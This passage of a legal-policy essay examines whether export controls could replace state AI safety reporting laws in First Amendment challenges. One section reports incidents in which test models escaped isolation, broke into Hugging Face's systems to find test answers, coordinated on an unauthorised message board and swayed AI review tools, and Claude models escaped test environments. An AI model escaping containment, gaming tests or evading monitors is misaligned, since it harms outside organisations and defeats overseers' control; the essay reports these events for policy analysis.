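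An approval law's burden on speech also depends on how often the agency refuses approval. If it approved almost every model within a month, the main burden would be delay, and a strict export licence could restrict more speech overall. A challenger would have to wait for a record of the agency's decisions or persuade a judge to assume that the agency would be strict.

A company challenging the three state laws can therefore easily rely on chip controls for premise 3, but it can rely on weight controls only if it gives up the claim that weights are speech. A company challenging a future approval law could also propose a licence for closed weights.

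## Would export controls prevent the same harms?

Premise 4 holds if export controls prevent catastrophes about as well as the domestic duty they would replace. Whether they do depends on how a catastrophe happens. The table lists six ways one could happen and what each kind of rule could do about them. The last column covers the three state laws and, where it makes a difference, an approval law like the one Amodei proposed.

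| Route to catastrophe | Chip controls | Weight controls | Domestic duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign state trains a dangerous model on US chips | Limit how many chips it can buy or rent | Nothing, since the state makes its own weights | Nothing |
| A foreign actor obtains a US model's weights | A little, since running the model takes chips | Block transfers that officials refuse to license; do less about theft | Large developers must explain how they protect unreleased weights |
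| Someone in the US misuses a hosted model | Nothing | Nothing | Large developers must explain their safeguards; an approval law could demand better ones |
| A developer's own system causes harm in testing or deployment | Nothing | Almost nothing | Large developers must plan for it, report some incidents and, in Illinois, undergo audits |
| A US developer publishes dangerous weights | A little, since users abroad need chips to run the model | Nothing at present, because published weights need no licence | The developer must publish a report on the model; an approval law could stop the release |
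| Someone uses foreign open weights against Americans | May delay the model | Nothing | Almost nothing |

A control on access to hosted models, such as the June 2026 letter, could also stop foreign users from misusing a model. It would stop Americans from doing so only if the developer had to switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did.

Weight controls do less to prevent theft because thieves don't apply for export licences. They can only make the developer more careful about who holds copies. Concern about theft may have influenced officials in June. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that the Commerce Department acted partly because a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. He warns that the report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it.

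### Do chip controls keep chips out of China?

BIS designed its chip controls for the first route, so they should work best there. Smuggling is the main reason to doubt that they do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

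Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first started with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which totaled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, and got a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each seemed to sell, which gave about 700,000.

The two results agree fairly well, but they rest on little evidence. Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors have charged employees of the server maker Supermicro. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, seemed to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Epoch AI also had to guess what share of smuggling is detected, and chose a median of 25%, partly because that is roughly the detection rate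 for tax evasion.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is similar, at about 169,000. But Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Customs records are a more independent check. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Some chips may reach China without a smuggling ring. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, lists direct acquisition by universities and research institutes among three ways restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users.

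Legal sales could soon matter more than smuggling. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January 2026 policy on H200s could allow exports of up to one million chips. An H200 has the same total processing performance as an H100, so one million would exceed Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled through 2025.

Even with these leaks, China has a small share of the world's AI chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's supply, including smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about 14% of the roughly 20 million worldwide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* counts only chips that Chinese companies own and did not smuggle, and puts their share at just over 5% at the end of 2025.

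China's domestic chip production has not filled the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that Chinese chips tend to have many defects and that many developers share the supply, which makes large training runs harder but not impossible.

Having only a seventh of the world's chips is a serious handicap for an industry that wants to compete with America's, but it is far more than anyone needs to train one dangerous model. At 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five months, and 10,000 is about 1.5% of the number that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in. Some capable models need much less computation. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴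 operations, which 758 H100s could perform at the same speed in under four months. A foreign data centre can rent roughly that many to a Chinese company without triggering the November 2026 rule.

Chip controls may therefore help the United States keep its lead in AI without stopping a determined government from training a particular model. A challenger who relies on these controls has to show that they would prevent such training.

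### How far behind are open-weight models?

Chip controls might still delay foreign developers. The gap between open-weight and closed models gives a rough idea of the delay, because Chinese companies published the leading open-weight models of 2026.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the gap had averaged four months since January. On its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, the average difference was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2. The error ranges of these two scores overlap, so the lag is only approximate. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

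In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison limited to hacking. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and also tested how far models could get through long attacks on simulated company networks. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. It did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier, but on the simulated networks it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. Through most of 2025 AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

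AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and they had no defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly overestimated the gap.

The gap in hacking may have stopped shrinking since then. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6 to 7 months, using a newer Z.ai model and a different set of tests. Open-weight models may also look better on public tests than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, found that public tests underestimated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones.

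None of these studies measured how much of the lag is due to chip controls. Chinese developers might trail because they lack chips, or because they train their models partly on the answers of American ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the second explanation for another Moonshot model. If that explanation is right, Chinese developers would stay behind however many chips they had. Chip controls therefore account for a delay of several months at most.

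Such a delay still has some value because, as AISI points out, it gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar help. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Firefox maker Mozilla, concedes that the June 2026 order could buy "friction and time". But he argues that the same abilities were becoming available elsewhere, and cites GLM-5.2.

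AISI's results suggest that Krikorian was too quick to compare GLM-5.2 with Mythos. He reports that an earlier version, Mythos Preview, finished AISI's simulated attack in three of ten attempts. In what appears to be the same exercise, GLM-5.2 typically stalled about a third of the way through. Foreigners who lost access to Mythos 5 in June could not download an equivalent. Krikorian's argument is stronger for the longer run, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it catches up. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 but still trailed the American models by a wide margin, and it did not refuse to help the testers with offensive hacking.

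### The break-ins of July 2026

The best evidence on the domestic routes to these harms comes from two American companies that lost control of their own tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in July, during internal tests of hacking ability, several of its models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. Nobody had told the models to attack anyone, and a main reason they did so was to find answers to the test.

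Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents, or copies of the models working on separate tasks, shared an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July.

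On 30 July Anthropic disclosed a similar failure. Its Claude models had broken out of their test environments and got into the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

No export control would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI is an American company, so limits on selling chips abroad do not restrict what it buys for research at home. The intrusion did not depend on anyone sending weights abroad or giving foreign customers access. A control on closed weights might have required a licence before OpenAI's foreign employees could work with the model, but it would not have made the test environment more secure.

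Export controls come closest to covering this kind of accident when a model copies its own weights to a foreign server. Officials might treat that as an unlicensed export and fine even a careful developer. This would give developers some reason to secure their models. But it would cover only escapes that cross a border, and OpenAI's models did their damage without moving their weights anywhere.

### Would a domestic duty have helped?

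California's reporting duty under SB 53 was in force during the Hugging Face intrusion but did not cover it. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the intrusion fell below the threshold. SB 53 counts loss of control only if someone is killed or injured, and the intrusion harmed computers and data.

A broader duty might have helped, because OpenAI had early signs of trouble. An internal team noticed in late May that a model under test was reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

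If the law had required a report whenever a model escaped its test environment, OpenAI would have had to report the May discovery by about mid-June under California's 15-day deadline, roughly four weeks before the intrusion. If only the 27 June alert had triggered the duty, California's deadline would have fallen on 12 July, a day too late, and the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois would have fallen on 30 June.

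A report alone would not have stopped the tests, since none of the three laws lets an agency order a developer to halt one. A reporting requirement would more likely help by making senior people at the company aware of problems, because staff would have to decide whether an event is reportable. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the agents' communication was, although a team had seen signs of it in May. This benefit seems plausible, but nobody has tested it on an AI company.

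OpenAI now wants a broader law that would cover what happened in July. Engadget reports that the company asked California to require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for serious incidents, specifically conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

Mandatory reporting would also show how common these incidents are. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the intrusion unprecedented but said he couldn't be sure while reporting was voluntary. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes him and reports his support for two federal bills on oversight and on shutting down dangerous models.

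The case for audits is more mixed. Outside researchers can find this kind of behaviour if a company lets them look, but finding it doesn't fix it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that METR published in May 2026. The study documented 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by escaping a test environment. OpenAI took part in the study, but the intrusion still happened two months later.

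The July investigation also shows why the terms of an audit matter. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI set the conditions and limited the investigators to the week of the attack. METR used AI tools to review the records, and Wijk said the agents' reasoning often swayed these tools. A legal duty could give auditors wider access, as Illinois does from 2028, but it would not make the tools more reliable. An auditor who comes once a year could also easily miss a failure that develops over six weeks.

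An approval law that applied only to releases would not have helped, since OpenAI never planned to release the model that caused most of the trouble. The law would also have to cover internal testing.

The July incidents show that a developer's own system can harm outsiders without help from any foreign actor. They are much weaker evidence that such an accident could reach the scale the state laws call catastrophic.

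### How the government describes its interest

A court judges an alternative by how well it serves the government's interest, so which of the six routes count depends largely on how that interest is worded.

If Congress passed an approval law to keep dangerous AI from foreign adversaries, the court would look mainly at a foreign state's own training and at the transfer or theft of American weights. Export controls address both more directly than a review of what a company releases in California, so the challenger would have a good argument. BIS's new rule on remote computing has this purpose. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

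If the law's purpose is to prevent mass-casualty harm from frontier models, a pathogen that someone develops in Ohio with a model's help counts as much as one developed abroad, and export controls do nothing about the one in Ohio. The challenger could argue that foreign routes carry most of the risk. If they carried 80% of it and export controls cut that by a quarter, the controls would remove 20% of the total risk, while a domestic duty that halved the other 20% would remove only 10%. But nobody has reliable figures for these quantities, and for the argument to succeed, the court would have to accept that more protection against foreign attackers makes up for none against domestic accidents.

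The state laws fit the second wording because their definition of catastrophic risk mentions neither nationality nor place. A federal law would be easier to challenge if its findings focused on China. Citing the foreign threat may help members of Congress win votes for a domestic safety duty, but it also makes export controls look like a substitute for that duty.

The interest can also vary with how officials decide which models need controls, and Hoefer distinguishes two approaches. Under the incremental-risk approach, officials ask whether a model lets an adversary do more than other available models already do. Under the capability-based approach, a sensitive ability is enough to justify controls, even if other available models share it. Hoefer thinks the second approach could cover nearly every frontier model, but he takes it seriously because nobody can withdraw an ability once it has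 spread.

If a court adopts the incremental-risk approach, the open-weight lag reduces the value of both kinds of rule. An attacker who can't use an American model in June may be able to download a similar one by winter, so a weight control and a duty to maintain safeguards both delay the attacker by several months. The lag doesn't reduce the value of rules that prevent accidents, though. A Chinese open-weight model doesn't make OpenAI's internal tests any safer, so a duty that covers those tests remains just as useful even if foreign developers catch up completely.

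### How much do the domestic duties prevent?

The challenger can reply that the domestic duties also have gaps, which is true, and that nobody has shown they work. Training Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of the computation that would bring it under SB 53, so the law would not cover the model even if California could enforce it against a company in Beijing. The threshold can exclude American open-weight models too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train gpt-oss-120b, which it published in August 2025, so a similar release today would not require a transparency report.

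The second part is mostly true as well. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and its reporting duty missed the Hugging Face intrusion. The legislators who wrote the three state laws responded by asking AI companies to agree on an independently verified pact to pace development. In KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), they said they did not see the pact as a replacement for government action, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

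*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report defends SB 53 as a way to produce the missing evidence, but accepts that California still has to make sure it hears about serious incidents. Export controls produce little evidence of this kind, since officials learn from a chip licence who is buying hardware, but not what happens in a developer's tests.

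This is a sensible reason to pass a law, but it is awkward to rely on under strict scrutiny, because a state that says it needs the law to learn how serious the danger is would be admitting that it lacks the kind of proof *Playboy* requires.

But this weakness does not make export controls a better alternative. If a reporting duty prevents no harm, the state may fail to show that the duty serves its interest, and the challenger can win without proposing an alternative. If the duty prevents even a few accidents like the one in July, it is more effective against them than export controls, which would not have prevented that one.

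## Does an alternative count if the state cannot adopt it or Washington has dropped it?

Premise 5 is that export controls are available to the government defending the law. California cannot adopt them, which is a problem for a company suing a state. The federal government adopted a control on model weights but later repealed it, which is a problem for a company suing over a federal safety law.

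### Why a state cannot run its own export controls

The Constitution's Import-Export Clause would not by itself stop California from requiring an export licence. The clause forbids states to tax imports or exports without the consent of Congress, except as needed to carry out inspections, and a licence requirement is not a tax.

The Commerce Clause would probably bar a state from adopting its own export controls. It gives Congress power over trade with foreign nations, and courts also use it to limit what states may do when Congress has not acted. The American Society of International Law's *TikTok v. Montana* explains that a state may not discriminate against foreign commerce or keep the federal government from speaking with one voice about it. In *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984), Alaska required buyers of state timber to have it partly processed there before shipping it abroad.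 The Supreme Court held that Congress had not authorised this rule, and four justices concluded that it violated the Commerce Clause even though Alaska owned the trees. California's position would probably be weaker, because it does not own the model weights whose export it would restrict.

The Supreme Court has also struck down state laws for interfering in foreign affairs:

- ***Zschernig v. Miller* (1968).** Oregon let foreigners inherit from its residents only if their country gave Americans the same right and would not confiscate the money. Heirs in East Germany challenged the law. The Court struck it down because it led state judges to pass judgment on communist governments.
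- ***Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000).** Massachusetts penalised companies that did business in Burma when they bid for state contracts. Three months after it passed the law, Congress imposed its own sanctions on Burma and let the President adjust them. The Court held unanimously that the state law got in the President's way, although both governments wanted the same thing.
- ***American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003).** California made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families. The President had agreed with Germany to settle such claims through a voluntary commission. The Court ruled 5–4 that the state law had to give way.

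A Californian export licence for weights would raise the problems in both *Zschernig* and *Crosby*. State officials would have to decide which countries they trusted with a model, and their list might differ from the one BIS uses.

A state has more freedom to control transfers within its borders. New Jersey's law on gun-printing files covers only recipients in the state, but it defines distribution to include lending, displaying or offering a file, according to the text reprinted in Defense Distributed's petition. A state could write a similar law for model weights, but that law would restrict what Americans may send to each other. If weights are speech, it would burden speech more than a duty to publish a safety report would.

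### Montana's TikTok ban

In 2023 Montana tried to address a foreign technology threat on its own by passing SB 419, which would have banned TikTok in the state and fined the company or an app store $10,000 each time a user opened the app. The ban would have lapsed if TikTok's Chinese parent had sold it to a company from a country not designated a foreign adversary. In *Alario v. Knudsen* (2023), Judge Donald Molloy of the federal trial court in Montana blocked the law a month before it was to take effect.

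Molloy applied intermediate scrutiny and held that Montana has no important interest in foreign policy. The state had compared SB 419 to a state law against terrorism. Molloy thought the comparison was weak because a terrorism law protects residents from violence whether or not a foreigner commits it, while SB 419 singled out one app because of its link to China.

Molloy also thought the ban burdened more speech than necessary, and Montana itself could adopt the other measures he considered. The legislature that passed the ban had also just passed a general data privacy law. According to Fortune (2023), TikTok suggested that Montana could have limited the data the app collects, and Molloy suggested public service announcements warning people about the app.

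TikTok's parent company was also negotiating a federal alternative with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks. Molloy cited these talks as a reason to think federal law preempted, or displaced, the state's ban, not as a milder measure that made the ban unnecessary. His ruling was preliminary and does not bind other courts, but it shows that a judge can give weight to a federal programme without treating it as a less restrictive alternative.

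### May a court fault a state for not using a federal power?

The Supreme Court's main precedent on compelled disclosure and milder measures is *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what percentage of their past collections had gone to charity. The Court struck the requirement down because the state had milder options. It could publish the financial forms that fundraisers already had to file or enforce its laws against fraud, both of which were within the state's own power.

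*McCullen*, the case about abortion clinics in Massachusetts, helps a state even more. Chief Justice Roberts cited the federal Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act, which punishes people who block or threaten patients, and wrote that Massachusetts could pass a similar law, as about a dozen other states had done. Although the federal law already applied at Massachusetts clinics, he treated it as a model for the state to copy and did not tell the state to leave the job to federal prosecutors. A state can't copy an export control in this way.

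A challenger could reply that the First Amendment protects speakers, and that a company forced to publish a report bears the same burden whether the state or the federal government could have avoided it. *Ashcroft* gives this some support, since the Court counted filtering software as a less restrictive alternative even though Congress could not make parents use it. *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) gives it stronger support. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the industry's own voluntary rating system had already reduced the need for the law by keeping most such games away from children who tried to buy them alone.

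These cases fit together if courts distinguish between protection that already exists and protection that someone else might provide. A state that burdens speech has to show a real need, taking into account federal rules that already reduce the danger. But it would be strange to strike down a state law because Congress or BIS could adopt a better rule and has chosen not to. The state cannot make them adopt it, and its residents would end up with neither protection. The same reasoning would also put many ordinary laws at risk. For example, if a state required fireworks shops to publish injury reports, the shops could object that Washington might restrict imports from China instead.

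On this view, a company suing California could point to today's chip controls but not to the control on weights, which is no longer in force. The company would then satisfy premise 5 but fail premise 4, because chip controls do almost nothing about accidents in American laboratories. *Playboy* lets a challenger propose an improved version of an existing measure, but in that case Congress had written the measure and could improve it.

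The law professor Michael Coenen (2017) studies cases in which a court compares a law with a more restrictive one. He suggests that the comparison can sometimes count against the law even if the more restrictive version might itself be unconstitutional. A challenger could argue from this that a less restrictive alternative need not be one the state could lawfully adopt. But a less restrictive alternative is supposed to serve the purpose of the law that the court strikes down, and a measure the state has no power to adopt cannot do that unless another government adopts it. The state has the better argument, though no Supreme Court decision squarely settles the point.

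### Preemption is a separate question

The federal government can override a state AI law without proving that the law violates anyone's right to speak. If a valid federal statute or regulation conflicts with the state law, the federal rule prevails, regardless of which burdens less speech.

President Trump used both approaches in his executive order of 11 December 2025. He told the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that they burden interstate commerce, conflict with federal rules or are otherwise unlawful. He told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, including any that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would replace conflicting state laws.

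The order can't preempt a state law, because the President needs authority from the Constitution or Congress to do that. The interstate commerce argument also became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California keep its ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raise most of the pigs (*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*).

Export controls would not help the task force much either. A developer can obtain its export licences and publish its Californian safety framework without breaking either law. TikTok made a related argument in Montana, claiming that the state could not regulate personal communications because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the President regulate them. Molloy rejected this because a federal law that does not regulate some conduct does not conflict with a state law that does. By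 the same reasoning, the fact that published weights need no export licence would not by itself preempt a state rule about publishing them.

*Garamendi* is the biggest concern for the states because the California law in that case also required disclosure. But that law concerned old European insurance policies, and the President was negotiating with foreign governments over those policies. The AI safety laws require developers to disclose what they do to prevent disasters and don't mention any country. They would be more vulnerable if the President made an international agreement on AI incidents and a state required reports that undermined it.

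The federal government also has a reason not to make the speech argument in this form. If a court held that the availability of export controls makes a state disclosure duty unconstitutional, a developer could cite the ruling against a federal disclosure standard. The argument would be stronger against the federal standard because the federal government, unlike a state, can use export controls.

### If Congress passes the safety law

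Congress can regulate both exports and domestic AI developers, so a company challenging a federal safety law could easily show that export controls are available in principle. The obvious control to propose is the diffusion rule, which BIS wrote and which covered model weights. The government would answer that it already tried and rejected that approach.

BIS repealed the diffusion rule but still has the power to adopt it again. ECRA lets BIS list items and require licences for them, and BIS could reissue the rule without asking for public comments. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency may not reissue a rule that Congress has voted down in substantially the same form without a new statute, but Congress never voted down the diffusion rule.

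In one version of its May 2025 announcement, BIS said the department had "announced" a rescission of the diffusion rule; in the other, it said the department had "initiated" one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect although nobody enforced it. GAO also found that the decision not to enforce it counted as a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress. A challenger could therefore have called the diffusion rule existing law as late as November 2026, but since the repeal it has to call it a proposal.

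That matters less in a federal case than in a state one, because the Court in *Playboy* required the federal government to rule out an improved measure that was only hypothetical. But the reasons for dropping a measure can be evidence that it would not work. Besides its complaint about innovation, the department said the rule burdened companies with regulatory requirements and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler called the previous administration's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

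Costs to companies carry little weight here, as *Minneapolis Star* suggests. Diplomatic damage is more relevant, because the US needs other governments to help it catch smugglers, and a rule that annoys them may be less effective. The charge that the rule was "counterproductive" would be the most damaging if it meant that the rule made Americans less safe, for example by pushing other countries to buy Chinese chips, but the department offered little evidence for it. The same agency had called the rule necessary for national security in January 2025, four months before disowning it. A change of President explains this reversal better than any new information about the rule's effects.

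Exporters never had to comply with most of the diffusion rule, so there is no record of how well it would have worked. In *Playboy*, the government could at least show that hardly anyone had asked for a free block in more than a year. The lack of evidence hurts the government under strict scrutiny, because the government has to prove that the alternative would fail. Under intermediate scrutiny, a court would probably accept a reasonable explanation from Congress for preferring a domestic duty.

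The November 2026 rule also makes it harder to claim that the government abandoned the whole approach. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made advanced chips, and Holland & Knight describes the new licence requirements as more targeted than the old ones. According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. A judge might therefore not find a settled government view of export controls.

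Some companies that might bring the challenge would also have to explain their past statements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the Senate in May 2025 that "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion" seemed roughly the right goal, though he added that this did not rule out guardrails. Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, said she was happy to see the rule go. A company may argue in court for a rule it once opposed, but government lawyers would quote the earlier testimony.

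After *McCullen*, Congress would be safest if it held hearings on export controls before passing a safety law and explained in the statute which dangers those controls do not address.

### Does selling chips to China undermine the government's case?

A challenger could also use export policy to attack the government's motive. BIS no longer presumes that it will refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. The challenger would ask why a government that considers advanced AI dangerous enough to justify burdening American developers' speech also licenses the sale of chips that help a rival build it.

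Lawyers call this an underinclusiveness argument. A law is underinclusive if it does not cover much of the conduct that causes the harm it targets. In *Brown*, California claimed that violent video games made children aggressive, but its ban did not cover violent cartoons or films, and it let a parent or even an uncle buy the games for a child. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that such gaps raise serious doubts about whether the government is really pursuing the interest it claims or disfavoring a particular speaker.

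The Court was more forgiving four years later, in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015). Florida forbids candidates for judge to personally ask for campaign money, and Lanell Williams-Yulee broke this rule by signing a fundraising letter. She pointed out that Florida let a candidate's campaign committee ask for money and let the candidate write thank-you notes to donors. The Court upheld the rule by five votes to four. Roberts wrote that a state need not address every part of a problem at once and may focus on the most pressing part. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, one of the five, would not have applied strict scrutiny, so the case is a slightly weaker precedent for surviving that test than it first appears.

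The main difference between the cases is that Florida's exceptions were consistent with its worry about judges personally asking for money, while California's made little sense if it really thought violent entertainment was harming children.

The H200 policy looks more like Florida's exceptions if the federal safety law is about accidents and misuse in the United States. A government can believe both that Nvidia should sell an older chip to Shanghai and that a laboratory in San Francisco should report when a model escapes its controls. The policy is also limited to the H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, according to the Federal Register. But if Congress justified the safety law mainly by the need to stay ahead of China, the chip sales would look much more like the gaps in *Brown*.

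The challenger would have some trouble combining its main argument, that export controls can replace the safety law, with the argument that the government has loosened those controls so much that it can't be serious about the danger. A party may make alternative arguments, but every example of lax licensing gives the judge another reason to doubt that export controls would work. So the challenger would have to propose stricter controls than the government now wants.

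### Federal leniency and state laws

A state has an easier answer because it doesn't issue the export licences. Scalia's reasoning was about the sincerity of the government that passed the law, and BIS's approval of a shipment to Shanghai is not evidence of California's motives. A state legislature might reasonably impose stricter safety mandates because it thinks federal export controls are too weak.

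Courts do hold states responsible for gaps in their own laws. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states, sided with newspapers against a Maryland law that made websites publish details of the political advertisements they carried. The law was meant to expose foreign interference in elections, and the court objected in part that Russian operatives in 2016 had relied mainly on unpaid posts, which the law did not cover. A developer suing California could make a similar argument about companies below the state's revenue threshold, which would be stronger than an argument about chips for China.

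Federal leniency could still hurt a state by making its law less effective. Molloy doubted that banning TikTok would protect Montanans' data, because China could also buy the data from brokers or steal it by hacking. It made no difference that Montana had not caused those problems. A developer could likewise argue that a safeguard on American models achieves little if Chinese companies use licensed American chips to train and publish equally dangerous ones. This is a fair objection to rules against misuse, but it does not apply to a duty to report accidents in the developer's own laboratory.

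A state also cannot expect the deference on national security that Congress received in *Humanitarian Law Project*. In the Montana case, ACLU and EFF (2023) argued that national security claims do not lighten a state's burden, and Molloy insisted on evidence. He discounted the news articles that Montana offered about Chinese access to data because a TikTok executive and the company's experts had contradicted them under oath. Lawfare predicted from his reasoning that a federal ban would do better in court, and the Supreme Court upheld one in *TikTok v. Garland*. The results differed partly because Congress had a much fuller record than Montana, and not only because a different government had acted.

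A state would therefore do better to leave China out of its defence, because relying on the foreign threat to get more deference would risk a loss on preemption. Molloy accepted that a state may protect its residents from violence even when a foreigner might be responsible, and the three AI safety laws fit that description.
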